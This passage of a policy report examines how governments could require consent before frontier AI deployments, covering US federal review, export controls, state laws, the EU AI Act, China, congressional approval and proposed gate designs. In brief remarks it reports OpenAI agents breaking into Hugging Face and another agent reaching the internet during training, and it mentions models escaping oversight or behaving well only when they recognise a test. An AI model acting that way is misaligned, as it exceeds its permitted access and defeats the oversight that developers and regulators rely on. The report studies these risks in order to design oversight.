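OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6 while Fable 5 was unavailable. It had been showing the model to the government for about a month, and Sam Altman discussed it with Lutnick on 24 June, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Two days later, OpenAI gave a small group of partners access to the model.

OpenAI's public announcement of this arrangement described little more than notice to the government, but a memo to staff reportedly described government consent. In the announcement, OpenAI said it was starting with a limited preview at the government's request and had told officials who was taking part. In the memo, Altman wrote that the government would approve access customer by customer, according to The Decoder, citing The Information. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under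 restrictions* (2026) reports a limit of around 20 partners at launch and describes the restrictions as stricter than OpenAI had expected.

De Mooy puts the limited stage at two weeks. She says nobody had defined when the government's review period began, what would justify extending it, or what would happen when it ended. The staged release therefore had no published test for moving to the next stage. The restrictions applied to customers, and these accounts mention no limit on what OpenAI's own staff could do with GPT-5.6 during that stage.

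### Whether voluntary review became consent

Some lawyers now question whether the framework is voluntary. Spencer Fane argues that orders backed by criminal penalties make it coercive in practice, and a law-firm article on Mondaq describes it as backed by the threat of immediate export controls. However, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI called its own arrangement voluntary and contrasted it with Anthropic's.

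The timing partly supports OpenAI. By 5 June, a week before Commerce acted against Anthropic, the company had agreed to follow the order, according to *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release* (Dent, 2026). The threat of a similar suspension therefore does not explain why OpenAI let officials examine its model.

The limit on customers is harder to call voluntary. OpenAI accepted it while Anthropic's best models were still under export controls, and told the government that it would prefer a different arrangement in the long term. Lutnick called Altman about the release even after OpenAI had shared its plans with other senior officials. OpenAI could legally have launched to everyone that day, but Anthropic's experience gave it good reason to expect trouble if it did.

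The government does not have to suspend models often to make developers wait, as a rough calculation shows. A developer loses at most 14 days of full sales during a two-week preview, while Anthropic lost 19 to the Fable 5 suspension. A developer that cared only about lost days would accept the preview if it thought the chance of a suspension was above 14 ÷ 19, or about 74 per cent. But nobody knew on 12 June how long the suspension would last, and a developer that feared 90 days offline would accept the preview at a chance of only about 16 per cent. The true threshold would be lower still, because a preview brings in some revenue, and customers who have built products on a model may not come back after it disappears.

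In June and July 2026, the voluntary review worked much like a consent rule for public releases of models with strong cyber abilities. Two cases in a single month are not proof of a lasting system, however. The White House accord of September relied on companies to police themselves, and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes this as an apparent move in the other direction. Yet in December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) said that a proposed licensing law would in effect formalise the administration's current approach.

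An informal consent rule is less useful than a formal one because a developer does not know what evidence will satisfy the government, and passing the review does not protect the developer from a later order. Anthropic had given officials access to its model, but three days after launch it lost the right to offer the model to foreigners.

The lack of standards also makes favouritism hard to rule out. Anthropic was already in court over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export controls. Rozenshtein cites reports that the government had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable abilities. This doesn't prove that officials were punishing the company, but applying a published standard would have let outsiders check whether Fable 5 failed it and whether other models would have failed too.

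Export controls may also be less effective next time. During the suspension, Anthropic changed its privacy policy so that it could collect information about users' nationality, according to the Mondaq article. A company that can identify foreign users could obey a similar order and keep serving Americans. The controls would then do little about an attacker in the United States or a model that escapes from an American data centre.

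### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 addresses developers' internal use of their models more directly than any federal measure. Kwon and Casper explain that a large developer's published safety framework must describe how it assesses catastrophic risks from this use, including the risk that a model gets around the developer's oversight. The developer must also review its assessments before deciding to release a model or "use it extensively internally".

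If the hypothetical developer is covered by SB 53, it must complete an internal review before it moves the 150,000 chips. Its own staff can do the review, and its managers can proceed whatever the staff conclude, provided they follow the company's framework. The state receives a confidential summary afterwards. If the developer started at full scale just after sending one quarterly summary, the AI copies would do about 74,000 years of continuous work in the 90 days before the next one.

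SB 53 does not define "extensively". A project that uses 30 per cent of a developer's chips surely qualifies, but the developer could argue that a first stage of 5,000 chips does not. This term is the only part of the law that ties a duty to the scale of use, and the developer is the first to judge whether its use is extensive. Detailed public reports are due only when a company releases a model.

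Officials also have no independent way to check the summaries, which do not have to include the underlying test results, so they rely partly on employees to report problems. SB 53 protects staff who work on critical safety risks if they report a danger, and large developers must give them an anonymous way to do so. Developers must report safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. That is small compared with the $10 billion gain in the earlier example, though a public lawsuit might harm the company more than the fine.

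New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is very similar to California's SB 53. Developers must report most incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with an office in the Department of Financial Services before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and renew it every two years.

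This registration is a form of notice. Kwon and Casper credit it with letting New York know which companies its law covers, whereas California has to work that out for itself. But the register will not show which models those companies run internally. The Act applies only to models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York, so a developer with all its staff and chips elsewhere could keep an unreleased model outside its scope. The Act also lacks SB 53's whistleblower protections.

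Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits from 2028. An auditor could compare a developer's reports with its records, which would address the weakness Kwon and Casper find in the other two laws. But an audit covers what a company has already done, so a fault an auditor finds a year into the hypothetical project may already be in the successor model.

### The European Union's power to restrict a model

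The European Union's AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that its model meets or will meet the compute threshold for systemic risk. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks. Developers that have signed the code of practice also give the Commission's AI Office a detailed report on each model they put on the market, but they do not have to wait for the office's approval.

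On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained powers to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require access to the source code. If it finds a serious systemic risk, it can require the developer to reduce that risk. It can also restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

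These powers let the Commission review a model and have it withdrawn from the market. Unlike with the Commerce Department's letter, a developer can read in advance what the Commission may do and on what grounds, and can challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice. But withdrawing a model from the market would not by itself stop its developer from using copies internally.

It is unclear whether the Act covers such copies. Kwon and Casper explain that it applies to AI systems that a company puts into service for its own use, but to general-purpose models only when a company places them on the market. Under Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, a model should count as being on the market if its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. The hypothetical developer will give its copies tools and access to its code, which would make them part of such a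 system, so on this reading the Act covers the model.

The developer's best defence is in the same recital, which says that the duties on models should not apply to purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. The developer could call its research an internal process. The Commission could answer that the copies are building the company's next product. The Commission's argument seems better, but the recital is not binding and can be read either way.

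The Act's exemption for science is less likely to help the developer. It covers systems built and used solely for scientific research and development, and Kwon and Casper argue that work to speed up a commercial product does not qualify. The developer's location could matter more. If the developer has all its staff and computers in the United States, it has put nothing into service in the European Union, and the Act probably does not apply until it offers the model there.

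The code of practice comes closest to a trigger based on scale. Signatories are supposed to reassess a model when its capabilities change materially, which the code says might happen through new tools or more inference compute. This covers increases in the model's capability rather than in the number of copies running. The developer also judges whether a change is material, so the managers of a project that grew by 10 per cent a week could describe every weekly increase as minor, even though the project would expand from 5,000 chips to more than 150,000 in 36 weeks.

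### Permission for public services in China

China has the clearest requirement for approval before a public launch. Under its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities before it offers the public a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this includes general-purpose chatbots. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, runs the system.

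The filing requirement works as a consent rule rather than a notice rule, because a company cannot lawfully launch until it has completed the filing, and officials can ask for changes before they accept it. It applies to services offered to the public, whatever the size of the deployment. Much of the assessment concerns the model's outputs, including whether they contain politically forbidden content, so a model could pass even if its ability to do research autonomously made it seriously dangerous.

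The measures explicitly exclude companies and research institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. So a Chinese developer with the same plan as the hypothetical developer would not need to file under them, even if it used every chip it owned.

### Where the 150,000 chips escape

Most of these rules assume a moment at which development ends and deployment begins. Kwon and Casper argue that internal use may have no such moment. A hypothetical developer's staff might start with a few copies of a model that suggest experiments, then let them write code, then connect them to the training system, while the copies could also learn from the company's own data. By March, the system might be very different from the one described in a January safety assessment, even if no change had required a new report.

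Several regimes let officials demand detailed information, but officials have to know what to ask for, and they may not know that an unreleased model exists. A developer could run one for years before anyone in government thought to ask about it. California's summaries and New York's register reduce this problem but do not remove it, because the developer still chooses how to describe its systems.

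None of these regimes has a trigger based on how much of its capacity a developer uses, and the training thresholds discussed earlier aren't based on this either.

| Regime | Trigger | Duty | Who must approve | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Planned release of a model the NSA designates for its cyber abilities | Voluntary review of up to 30 days | Nobody on paper; in mid-2026, federal officials in practice | Only if the developer volunteers the model |
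| US export controls, as used on Fable 5 | A letter from Commerce to one company | Consent, through a licence | Commerce Department | Bars foreign staff without a licence; no limit on scale |
| California SB 53 | Release, or "extensive" internal use, by a large developer | Notice, and review by the developer itself | Nobody outside the company | Yes, through confidential summaries |
| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | As in California, with a link to New York | Registration and notice, and review by the developer itself | Nobody outside the company | Yes, through confidential summaries |
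| Illinois SB 315, audits from 2028 | Set by date, not by a particular deployment | Review after the fact | Nobody beforehand | Depends on what the audit covers |
| EU AI Act | General-purpose model with systemic risk | Notice and review; the Commission can restrict or withdraw the model | Nobody beforehand | Disputed, and unlikely if all the work is outside the EU |
| China's Interim Measures | Public service that could influence opinion | Security assessment and filing, which amount to consent | Cyberspace Administration of China | No |

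## Rival designs for a mandatory government gate

By the end of 2026, company leaders, researchers and members of Congress had proposed laws that would go further than any of these regimes. Most would create a gate, meaning that someone outside the company would test a model and could hold it back. The proposals differ on who that should be. Few specify how long the testers may take or what happens if they run late, and without those details a developer cannot tell whether it really needs permission.

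### An agency modelled on aviation

Amodei's June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares frontier models to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, which a modern economy needs but which can kill many people if companies design or operate them badly. It proposes that a qualified third party test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse the release of a model that posed unacceptable risks. The testers could work for an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.

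Amodei previously thought transparency laws such as SB 53 were the right approach. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take or how to test for them, so a detailed law might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. He thinks Claude Mythos Preview has removed that doubt for cybersecurity, and that biological risks may follow soon. His argument is stronger for cybersecurity, where testers can watch a model break into a computer, than for loss of control, where a model may behave well because it has recognised the test.

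Anthropic published a more detailed framework alongside the essay. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, the framework would let the government block models that pose a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", and fines would depend on a company's global revenue and rise with repeated violations. Anthropic (2026) says in the framework that it is more confident about some parts than others.

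The aviation comparison suggests a strict rule, because an airline cannot carry passengers on a new type of airliner until the FAA certifies its design. But under Anthropic's draft federal bill, the developer could go ahead unless the Commerce Department persuaded a judge to intervene. The essay sets no deadline for the testers and describes no appeal.

The proposal addresses the danger posed by the hypothetical developer, whose 150,000 chips would run the kind of automated research that Amodei lists. However, he writes mostly about blocking releases, and this developer does not plan to release anything. The draft bill also covers a model's use, so it could apply to the project if Commerce learned of it in time.

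### A standards body that the industry pays for

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published a rival plan in July 2026, a few weeks after the Fable 5 suspension. According to TechCentral, a South African technology news site, he wants a standards body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that polices Wall Street under government oversight. AI companies would fund the new body. Independent technical experts would make up most of its board, alongside representatives of industry, government and the open-source community.

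At first, developers would volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, every frontier model would have to pass them before deployment in the United States, including foreign models and those with public weights. Hassabis wanted the body to start work before the end of 2026. He told Axios that companies would want to take part because being tested would carry some prestige.

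The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed the plan within a day, though Elon Musk called it only a good starting point for discussion. They had reason to support it, because companies could prepare for a published test and repair faults found after release through an agreed process instead of suddenly losing a model.

Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, doubts that the voluntary stage would achieve much. He points out that comparable international bodies, such as the Basel committee on banking, worked because countries and banks that ignored them faced real consequences. Hassabis also set no date for the change from voluntary to compulsory tests, so companies that liked the first stage could keep finding reasons to extend it.

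Neither stage would reach the hypothetical research project, because both depend on a release.

### Approval before training starts

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts the first checkpoint much earlier. A developer planning a training run above a compute threshold, set at 10^26 operations for now, would at first notify the government. In later phases it would submit a safety case, and eventually it would need approval before training, as scientists already do for some high-risk biological experiments. After training, regulators could use independent tests to decide whether to authorise deployment. If they were not satisfied, they could require more tests, stronger safeguards or further training.

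Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, would enforce oversight through access to chips. A company that refused oversight could not build up the large stock of advanced chips that frontier training requires. Auditors would also receive anonymised usage reports from large data centres. In one method he describes, auditors send a cryptographic challenge to a random chip, and a late reply suggests that the chip may be busy with an undeclared training run.

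He argues that the burden would be modest because only a few companies train frontier models, they do so only once or twice a year, and they already plan these runs carefully. That was a reasonable estimate for training, but it would not hold for internal deployments, which a developer can start or enlarge in an afternoon.

If the hypothetical model took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, officials would know about it before it existed. They could attach a condition to the training permit, such as a cap of 5,000 chips on in-house use until a second review. Without such a condition, the developer's in-house use of the model might still go unnoticed. The audits Belfield describes reveal that a chip is busy, but not what it is being used for, and he does not make clear whether the deployment gate would cover a model that its developer does not release.

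### Hazard levels and resident examiners

Laboratories that handle dangerous microbes work at one of four biosafety levels, each with its own required precautions. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a short paper from November 2026, proposes a similar scale for AI. The paper names no author or sponsor, so readers cannot tell what interest its writers have in the outcome.

The national standards institute, the Department of Energy's laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would define the levels and the safeguards for each. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Officials would test it against real incidents and publish it within six months.

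Federal examiners would then work inside the leading developers, as bank examiners and nuclear inspectors do, and check the safeguards while the companies built their models. They would have full access to models and facilities. Their position would be stronger than that of METR's staff at Anthropic, who have access only because the company agreed to it. A company that knowingly hid serious risks could face civil liability.

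On-site examiners would probably learn about the hypothetical project before it started. But the paper does not state that they could stop it, and it sets no deadline or appeal process for a disputed finding. It also bars examiners from overseeing business decisions. The developer could argue that dividing up its own chips is a business decision, so a law based on this paper should state that examiners can oversee large internal deployments.

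### Overseeing the developer instead of each model

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that a law should cover large developers, whatever models they build. The law might apply once a company's annual spending on AI research or compute passes a threshold. They estimate that only five to ten firms in the United States build frontier systems.

They object that a threshold based on training compute is hard even to define. A developer may generate artificial training data with another model, and a regulator would have to decide whether that computation counts. Training runs often fail and restart from an earlier point, so developers repeat some of the computation. If a model keeps learning while people use it, all of its use might count as training.

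One of their examples closely resembles the hypothetical project. A model above the threshold discovers a more efficient design, and the developer uses it to train a successor with less compute, below the threshold. The successor then finds an even better design, which is used to train a third model. It is unclear whether the law should cover the second and third models because they descend from the first, or how much that should depend on the role people played in developing them. Lawmakers would not have to settle this question if the law covered the developer rather than individual models.

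Regulating the company also covers dangers that no test of a finished model can reveal. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention the handling of secret algorithms and the risk that an insider sabotages a company's safety-critical systems. They also think that many dangerous properties would first appear during training, and that the main task for now is to help officials and the public understand the risks.

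However, their paper is about whom to regulate, and they deliberately leave open what the duties should be. Mandatory disclosure would fit their design, as would a rule requiring a covered developer to get consent before putting 30 per cent of its chips on one project. Their disagreement with Amodei is therefore limited to the trigger, and a government could combine their trigger with his power to block.

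A much stricter proposal would license the companies themselves. Under Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act, an AI company worth at least $1 billion would need a charter from Congress and would have to renew it every ten years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). High-risk systems would also need federal approval before release. Renewal every ten years is far too infrequent to control capacity, since a developer could multiply its chips many times in between. Approving individual systems would not help with the hypothetical project either, because that requirement also applies only when a system is released.

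### The case for having no gate

Other critics think the government should not have this power at all. Londono, writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, sees the voluntary White House accord as a positive step towards self-regulation in many ways. Sriram Krishnan, who advised the White House on AI until the end of June 2026, told the Financial Times that "there will not be an FDA for AI". After the Fable 5 suspension, the R Street Institute, a free-market group, warned that officials now had a tool they could use against any company they found inconvenient.

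Their best argument is that officials know less than the companies they would control, and Amodei accepts that this is a general problem. If the officials do not understand the model, a gate gives them power without making anyone safer.

But R Street warns about a power officials used without published standards, and a well-drafted law could restrict that power. Self-regulation also has a poor recent record. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while the company was following its own rules, and another agent reached the internet two months later.

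Those incidents are better evidence for oversight of internal work than for the gates that Hassabis and Jayapal propose. Both happened inside OpenAI, one during an evaluation and the other during a training run, so a test before release would have come too late. Americans for Responsible Innovation and a coalition of other groups made this point when they wrote to the Senate in September, asking for more examination of models before companies deploy them "both internally and externally" (ARI, 2026).

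### How the designs compare

| Design | Trigger | Who decides | Deadline | If it passes | Appeal | The 150,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation-style agency | Training compute | Government, after outside tests | None set | Under Anthropic's draft bill, the developer proceeds | Under the draft bill, a judge rules first | Covered if the law includes internal use |
| Industry-funded standards body | Planned release of a frontier model | The body, once tests are compulsory | Up to 30 days at first | Not stated | Not stated | Not covered |
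| Approval tied to compute | Training above 10^26 operations | Regulators | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Training covered, later use unclear |
| Hazard levels and examiners | The model's hazard level | Agencies set safeguards, examiners check them | None for a single model | Not stated | Not stated | Seen by examiners, with no stated power to stop it |
| Oversight of the developer | Annual spending on AI | Left open | Left open | Left open | Left open | Covered, but the duties are undecided |
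| No gate | None | The developer | None | The developer proceeds | Not needed | Not covered |

### What silence means

Every gate needs a rule for what happens if officials have not decided by the deadline. If deployment can then go ahead, the gate is really a review, because officials can stop deployment only by acting in time. If deployment has to wait, the gate is a veto that officials can use by doing nothing, possibly without ever having to give a reason.

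Suppose an agency receives six plans a month and has enough staff to review four. If a plan is approved when the agency doesn't respond, two plans a month go ahead unexamined, and a developer with a weak case has a reason to apply when the agency is busiest. If a plan is refused unless the agency approves it, 24 plans are waiting after a year, and the next one will wait six months for review, almost as long as the average gap between American and Chinese models.

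The default also affects how many mistakes the gate makes. The single reviewer in the earlier example caught 60 per cent of harmful plans and wrongly blocked 10 per cent of safe ones. If the reviewer finishes only two-thirds of plans on time, approval by default lets through 60 per cent of harmful plans, compared with 40 per cent when every review is on time. Refusal by default lets through about 27 per cent, but holds up 40 per cent of safe plans.

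De Mooy wants to set a time limit on federal review and allow the model's release if the limit expires. Officials who wanted to keep restricting the model would then have to name a law that allowed it and explain why. She would also limit them to a short list of decisions, such as approval with conditions or a delay of fixed length, and require written reasons for each decision.

Release by default is sensible when officials can withdraw a model later without much harm, but it is a bad rule for a project that could produce a successor model before officials finish reviewing the application. American drug law uses both this default and its opposite. A company may start testing a new drug on people 30 days after it applies, unless the Food and Drug Administration objects, but it may not sell the drug until the agency has approved it. A trial involves relatively few people under close observation,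 while a drug on sale can reach millions.

An AI law could do the same. The hypothetical developer might start with 5,000 chips if officials had not objected within 30 days, provided the copies could only suggest changes to code. It would need explicit approval before it moved to 150,000. To stop officials from blocking a project by never deciding, the law could let the developer ask a court to order a decision once the deadline had passed. The court could not dictate the outcome. American courts can already order federal agencies to act after an unreasonable delay.

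The law also needs to specify when the review period starts. Otherwise officials could delay it by repeatedly calling an application incomplete, and a developer could start it by submitting a few vague pages. Allowing officials to pause the review once, to request missing evidence, would limit both tactics.

De Mooy would let a developer appeal to a different government authority, and would have officials explain their evidence with only narrow redactions for national security. A refusal should stand until the appeal is over, because refusing permission for a dangerous project would achieve little if the developer could deploy in the meantime. The appeal should take days or weeks, because a developer that wins after a year has still lost most of the value of its model.

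### Favouritism and capture

A president could use a gate to punish a company he disliked or reward one that supported him. Amodei tries to prevent this by limiting the power to four named risks and requiring protection against political favouritism, but his essay does not say what that protection would be. Published tests and written reasons would make favouritism easier to expose.

These limits would achieve little if officials could bypass them. TechCentral notes that Hassabis's plan would leave the government's export-control powers in place, so a model could pass every test and still be pulled from the market the following week. A law that creates a gate should also let officials suspend an approved model only on new evidence and with a prompt hearing.

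The opposite danger is that the companies could come to control the gate. Hassabis's standards body would depend on their money, though the independent majority on its board should help. Drug companies pay fees to the Food and Drug Administration, so industry funding is not unusual. The danger is much greater if a company can withhold the money after an unwelcome result. A compulsory charge set by law would prevent that.

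Amodei's private evaluators could have a similar problem. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that created mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them, and many securities with top ratings later failed. AI developers might also look for the most lenient evaluator. The government could prevent this by assigning the evaluators itself and paying them from a common fund.

### Small firms, foreign firms and public weights

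Established companies may welcome a gate because new competitors would find it expensive. If a review costs $5 million, it adds half a per cent to the cost of a $1 billion model but doubles the cost of a $5 million one. Hassabis would exempt start-ups and academic systems for this reason. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a fixed compute limit covers more companies as computing gets cheaper. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, addressed this by also limiting its coverage to models whose training compute cost at least $100 million.

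A threshold based on company size would miss a small firm that adapted a powerful public model to design pathogens. Triggers based on capability and use would still be necessary for such cases, but they need not impose a full review on every start-up.

Foreign developers are harder to cover. An American law can bar companies from offering an unapproved foreign model to American customers, and bar American cloud providers from hosting it. TechCentral notes that Hassabis does not explain how an American body would make Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Zhipu submit their models. Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, argues that security comes from broad access, and he released the company's latest model with public weights, which nobody can withdraw.

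The availability of Chinese model weights makes a gate less effective against misuse by individuals, who can download a foreign model whatever the law requires. It matters much less for the hypothetical deployment, which needs 150,000 chips in data centres that American officials can find, and it would not make that project safe. The objection is therefore weaker against a gate for large deployments than against a gate for every powerful model.

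### Finding people who can run the tests

Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that the American government is short of technical experts and regulatory capacity, and that a threshold covering too many models would distract the experts it has. OpenAI's proposal of June 2026 faces the same difficulty, even though its outside evaluator could not block a deployment. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that most of what that plan needs to work does not exist yet, including the institutions that would assess the models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* now asks governments to strengthen the public institutions that evaluate models before deployment.

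An agency would not need many examiners at first. If it placed six, as METR has done at Anthropic, at each of ten developers, it would need 60. It would have more trouble paying them enough to turn down jobs at the companies they examined, and getting enough compute to repeat the companies' tests. Private evaluators and industry fees could help with both problems, but they would bring back the danger of capture.

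The shortage is a good reason to begin with a few very large deployments, but it does little to justify waiting, because an agency that has never examined a frontier developer will not gain the necessary experience by holding off until one requests a review. It would still be unwise to give a new agency a broad veto before it has shown that it can meet its deadlines.

### The bills before Congress

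Congress had enacted none of these designs by early December 2026. Several bills would create weaker powers, and some would go much further.

The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 would cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations. De Mooy describes it as a bill for transparency, independent audits and security testing. On that description, the government would learn more about the hypothetical developer, but the developer would not have to wait for approval.

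The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, is closer to a gate. It would have the Department of Energy run an evaluation programme and would bar developers from deploying an advanced system unless they took part. Violators would face fines of at least $1 million a day. However, the Act defines deployment as providing access outside the developer's custody, so it would not cover the invented project.

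The FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in June 2026, would cover internal use. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) says it would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use if the activity "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". Because this is a power to halt, the Secretary would have to discover the hypothetical project and make that finding in time to prevent harm.

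In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were also drafting a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. The draft would override state AI laws. That could leave the public worse off if the federal power is narrow, because companies might no longer have to send California their summaries of internal risk. The coalition that wrote to the Senate wants Congress to set a minimum and let states add to it.

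At the strict end, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause advanced AI development until Congress had set up an agency to protect the public. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would also prohibit the release of superintelligence, which Crowell & Moring says is defined partly by the ability to accelerate AI research. Senator Mark Warner has proposed a less drastic federal process to test and verify models. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) describes similar principles from Cantwell, the leading Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee.

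Bills that have not passed will lapse when the new Congress begins in January 2027. Democrats will then hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, and 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives to override a veto by President Trump.

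Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee until January, said he hoped the parties would find common ground on catastrophic risk, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. But Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported on 1 December that Amodei's proposals had met a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

Lau and colleagues relay a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would override only state laws that are less strict. It would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. The invented developer wants to use its 150,000 chips for this kind of work. The reported changes do not include a requirement to get approval before the work begins.

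## Consent from legislatures and from other countries

The bills before Congress would regulate AI companies, but a government can also deploy AI itself. An agency that answers to the president can hold back a company's model but would struggle to refuse the president's own plans. Consent for those plans would have to come from the legislature or, for the very largest projects, from other countries.

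### A vote in Congress on each deployment

A detailed plan for the legislature comes from O'Keefe (2026), in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*. It would work like this:

1. Congress lists "Protected Use Cases", government functions where abuse could threaten the constitutional order and a later remedy would do little good. Candidates include criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and military deployments at home.
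2. Congress bans AI in those functions unless a statute allows it. Standing exceptions cover low-risk classes, such as narrow AI systems, and all development and testing.
3. Agencies build and test prototypes with a generous budget, and ask the relevant committees which tests they want.
4. The president sends Congress a report on the proposed system. It gives the test results and safeguards, and says who may use the system, for what, and which later changes the agency may make.
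5. After negotiations, Congress passes an ordinary law that authorises this one deployment. The ban still applies to every other system.
6. Congress monitors the system and can allow a larger deployment as it gains confidence.

Federal employees who wilfully broke the ban would face civil and criminal penalties, and so would companies that wilfully helped them.

O'Keefe gives the example of a system that combines data the government lawfully holds or can buy, including mortgage applications and footage from public cameras. The system looks for possible crimes, obtains warrants and recommends prosecutions. It might catch many real criminals, but it could also search the records of a president's opponents and ignore those of his friends. Defendants rarely prove in court that prosecutors singled them out.

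Like the argument about coups, the proposal starts from the worry that AI could replace the soldiers and civil servants who might refuse an unlawful order. O'Keefe adds that the Senate confirms only the most senior officials because it has no time to examine the rest. That was sensible when one bad junior official could do only limited harm. If a single AI system did the work of a whole department, its design would matter at least as much as who ran the department.

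He also doubts that Congress could write good enough rules in advance. Every law has gaps, and a clever AI system would be good at finding them. Judging one finished system is easier than foreseeing every choice its builders might make. Similarly, senators at a confirmation hearing can assess a nominee's character without having defined good character in a statute.

This is a true consent rule, because a deployment has to wait until Congress approves it. Most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to overcome a filibuster, so 41 could block a deployment. Withdrawing approval would be even harder, because the president could veto the repeal and Congress would need two-thirds of both chambers to override the veto. O'Keefe suggests expiry dates for particularly risky deployments. Because repeal would be so hard, every approval should expire, so that a president who wants to keep a system has to ask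 Congress again.

Approvals could also go out of date. O'Keefe would let agencies maintain a system, improve its interface and strengthen its cybersecurity without another vote, but would forbid them to adapt it to riskier uses. Agencies will often want to replace the underlying model with a more capable one, which falls between these two cases. A sensible law would require the new model to pass the same tests and send it back to Congress if it had dangerous new abilities.

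O'Keefe accepts that the government might lose useful technology because Congress is gridlocked, but he thinks automating the executive branch without stronger oversight would be disastrous. He points out that early Congresses set the number of troops and even their daily rations, and that Congress still takes part in major weapons purchases. He would also give Congress a research office, with separate staff for the majority and minority parties and some shared experts, so that members need not rely on the executive's account of its own systems.

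This reply shows that someone should check the executive, but not that Congress would do it well. A partial remedy could come from trade policy, where Congress has at times guaranteed agreements a vote by a deadline, without amendments or a filibuster. A similar procedure for AI would stop a minority of senators from stalling a useful system. But it would also remove the minority's power to stop a dangerous one if the president's party controlled both chambers. Congress could use the fast procedure for small trials and keep the ordinary one for national deployments.

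Enforcement is another weak point. The Justice Department, which answers to the president, would decide whether to prosecute officials who broke the ban, and the president could pardon them. Congress would probably do better to refuse to fund any system it had not approved.

### Approving weapons and approving orders

A vote in Congress would be too slow for many military decisions. One proposed safeguard would require several people to approve any order to a large group of autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action.

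If an order to more than 1,000 armed drones needed approval from three of five people, a commander could avoid the rule by giving ten separate orders, each to 900 drones. The rule would therefore have to count orders for the same operation together, as a limit on chips must count related projects together. It would also need an exception for self-defence, because nobody can consult three approvers when missiles are minutes away. The approvers might authorise defensive fire in advance for a fixed area and period.

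The choice of approvers matters even more. American nuclear forces have a two-person rule, under which nobody may handle or launch a nuclear weapon alone, but only the president decides whether to use one. The second person can stop an unauthorised launch but has no say in the president's decision. If every approver for a drone force served under the president, he could replace anyone who refused. For operations inside the United States, at least one approver should be someone he cannot dismiss, such as a judge. Presidents would probably object that this interferes with their powers as commander-in-chief. That objection is weaker for domestic operations, because the Posse Comitatus Act already bars the regular armed forces from law enforcement unless Congress or the constitution expressly allows it.

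The existing American rule covers weapons rather than orders. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), a directive on autonomous weapons, applies from design to use in the field. All new weapons go through tests and reviews, but the department says most autonomous ones also need a review by senior officials before development and again before deployment. Under the directive, three officials must approve at each stage. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) adds that the controls must be "readily understandable to trained operators".

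This rule requires consent within the department, but not from anyone outside the executive branch. It also applies to a type of weapon, regardless of quantity. Once officials have approved a drone, the army does not need another senior review just because it buys 50,000 instead of 500 or puts them all under one officer's command.

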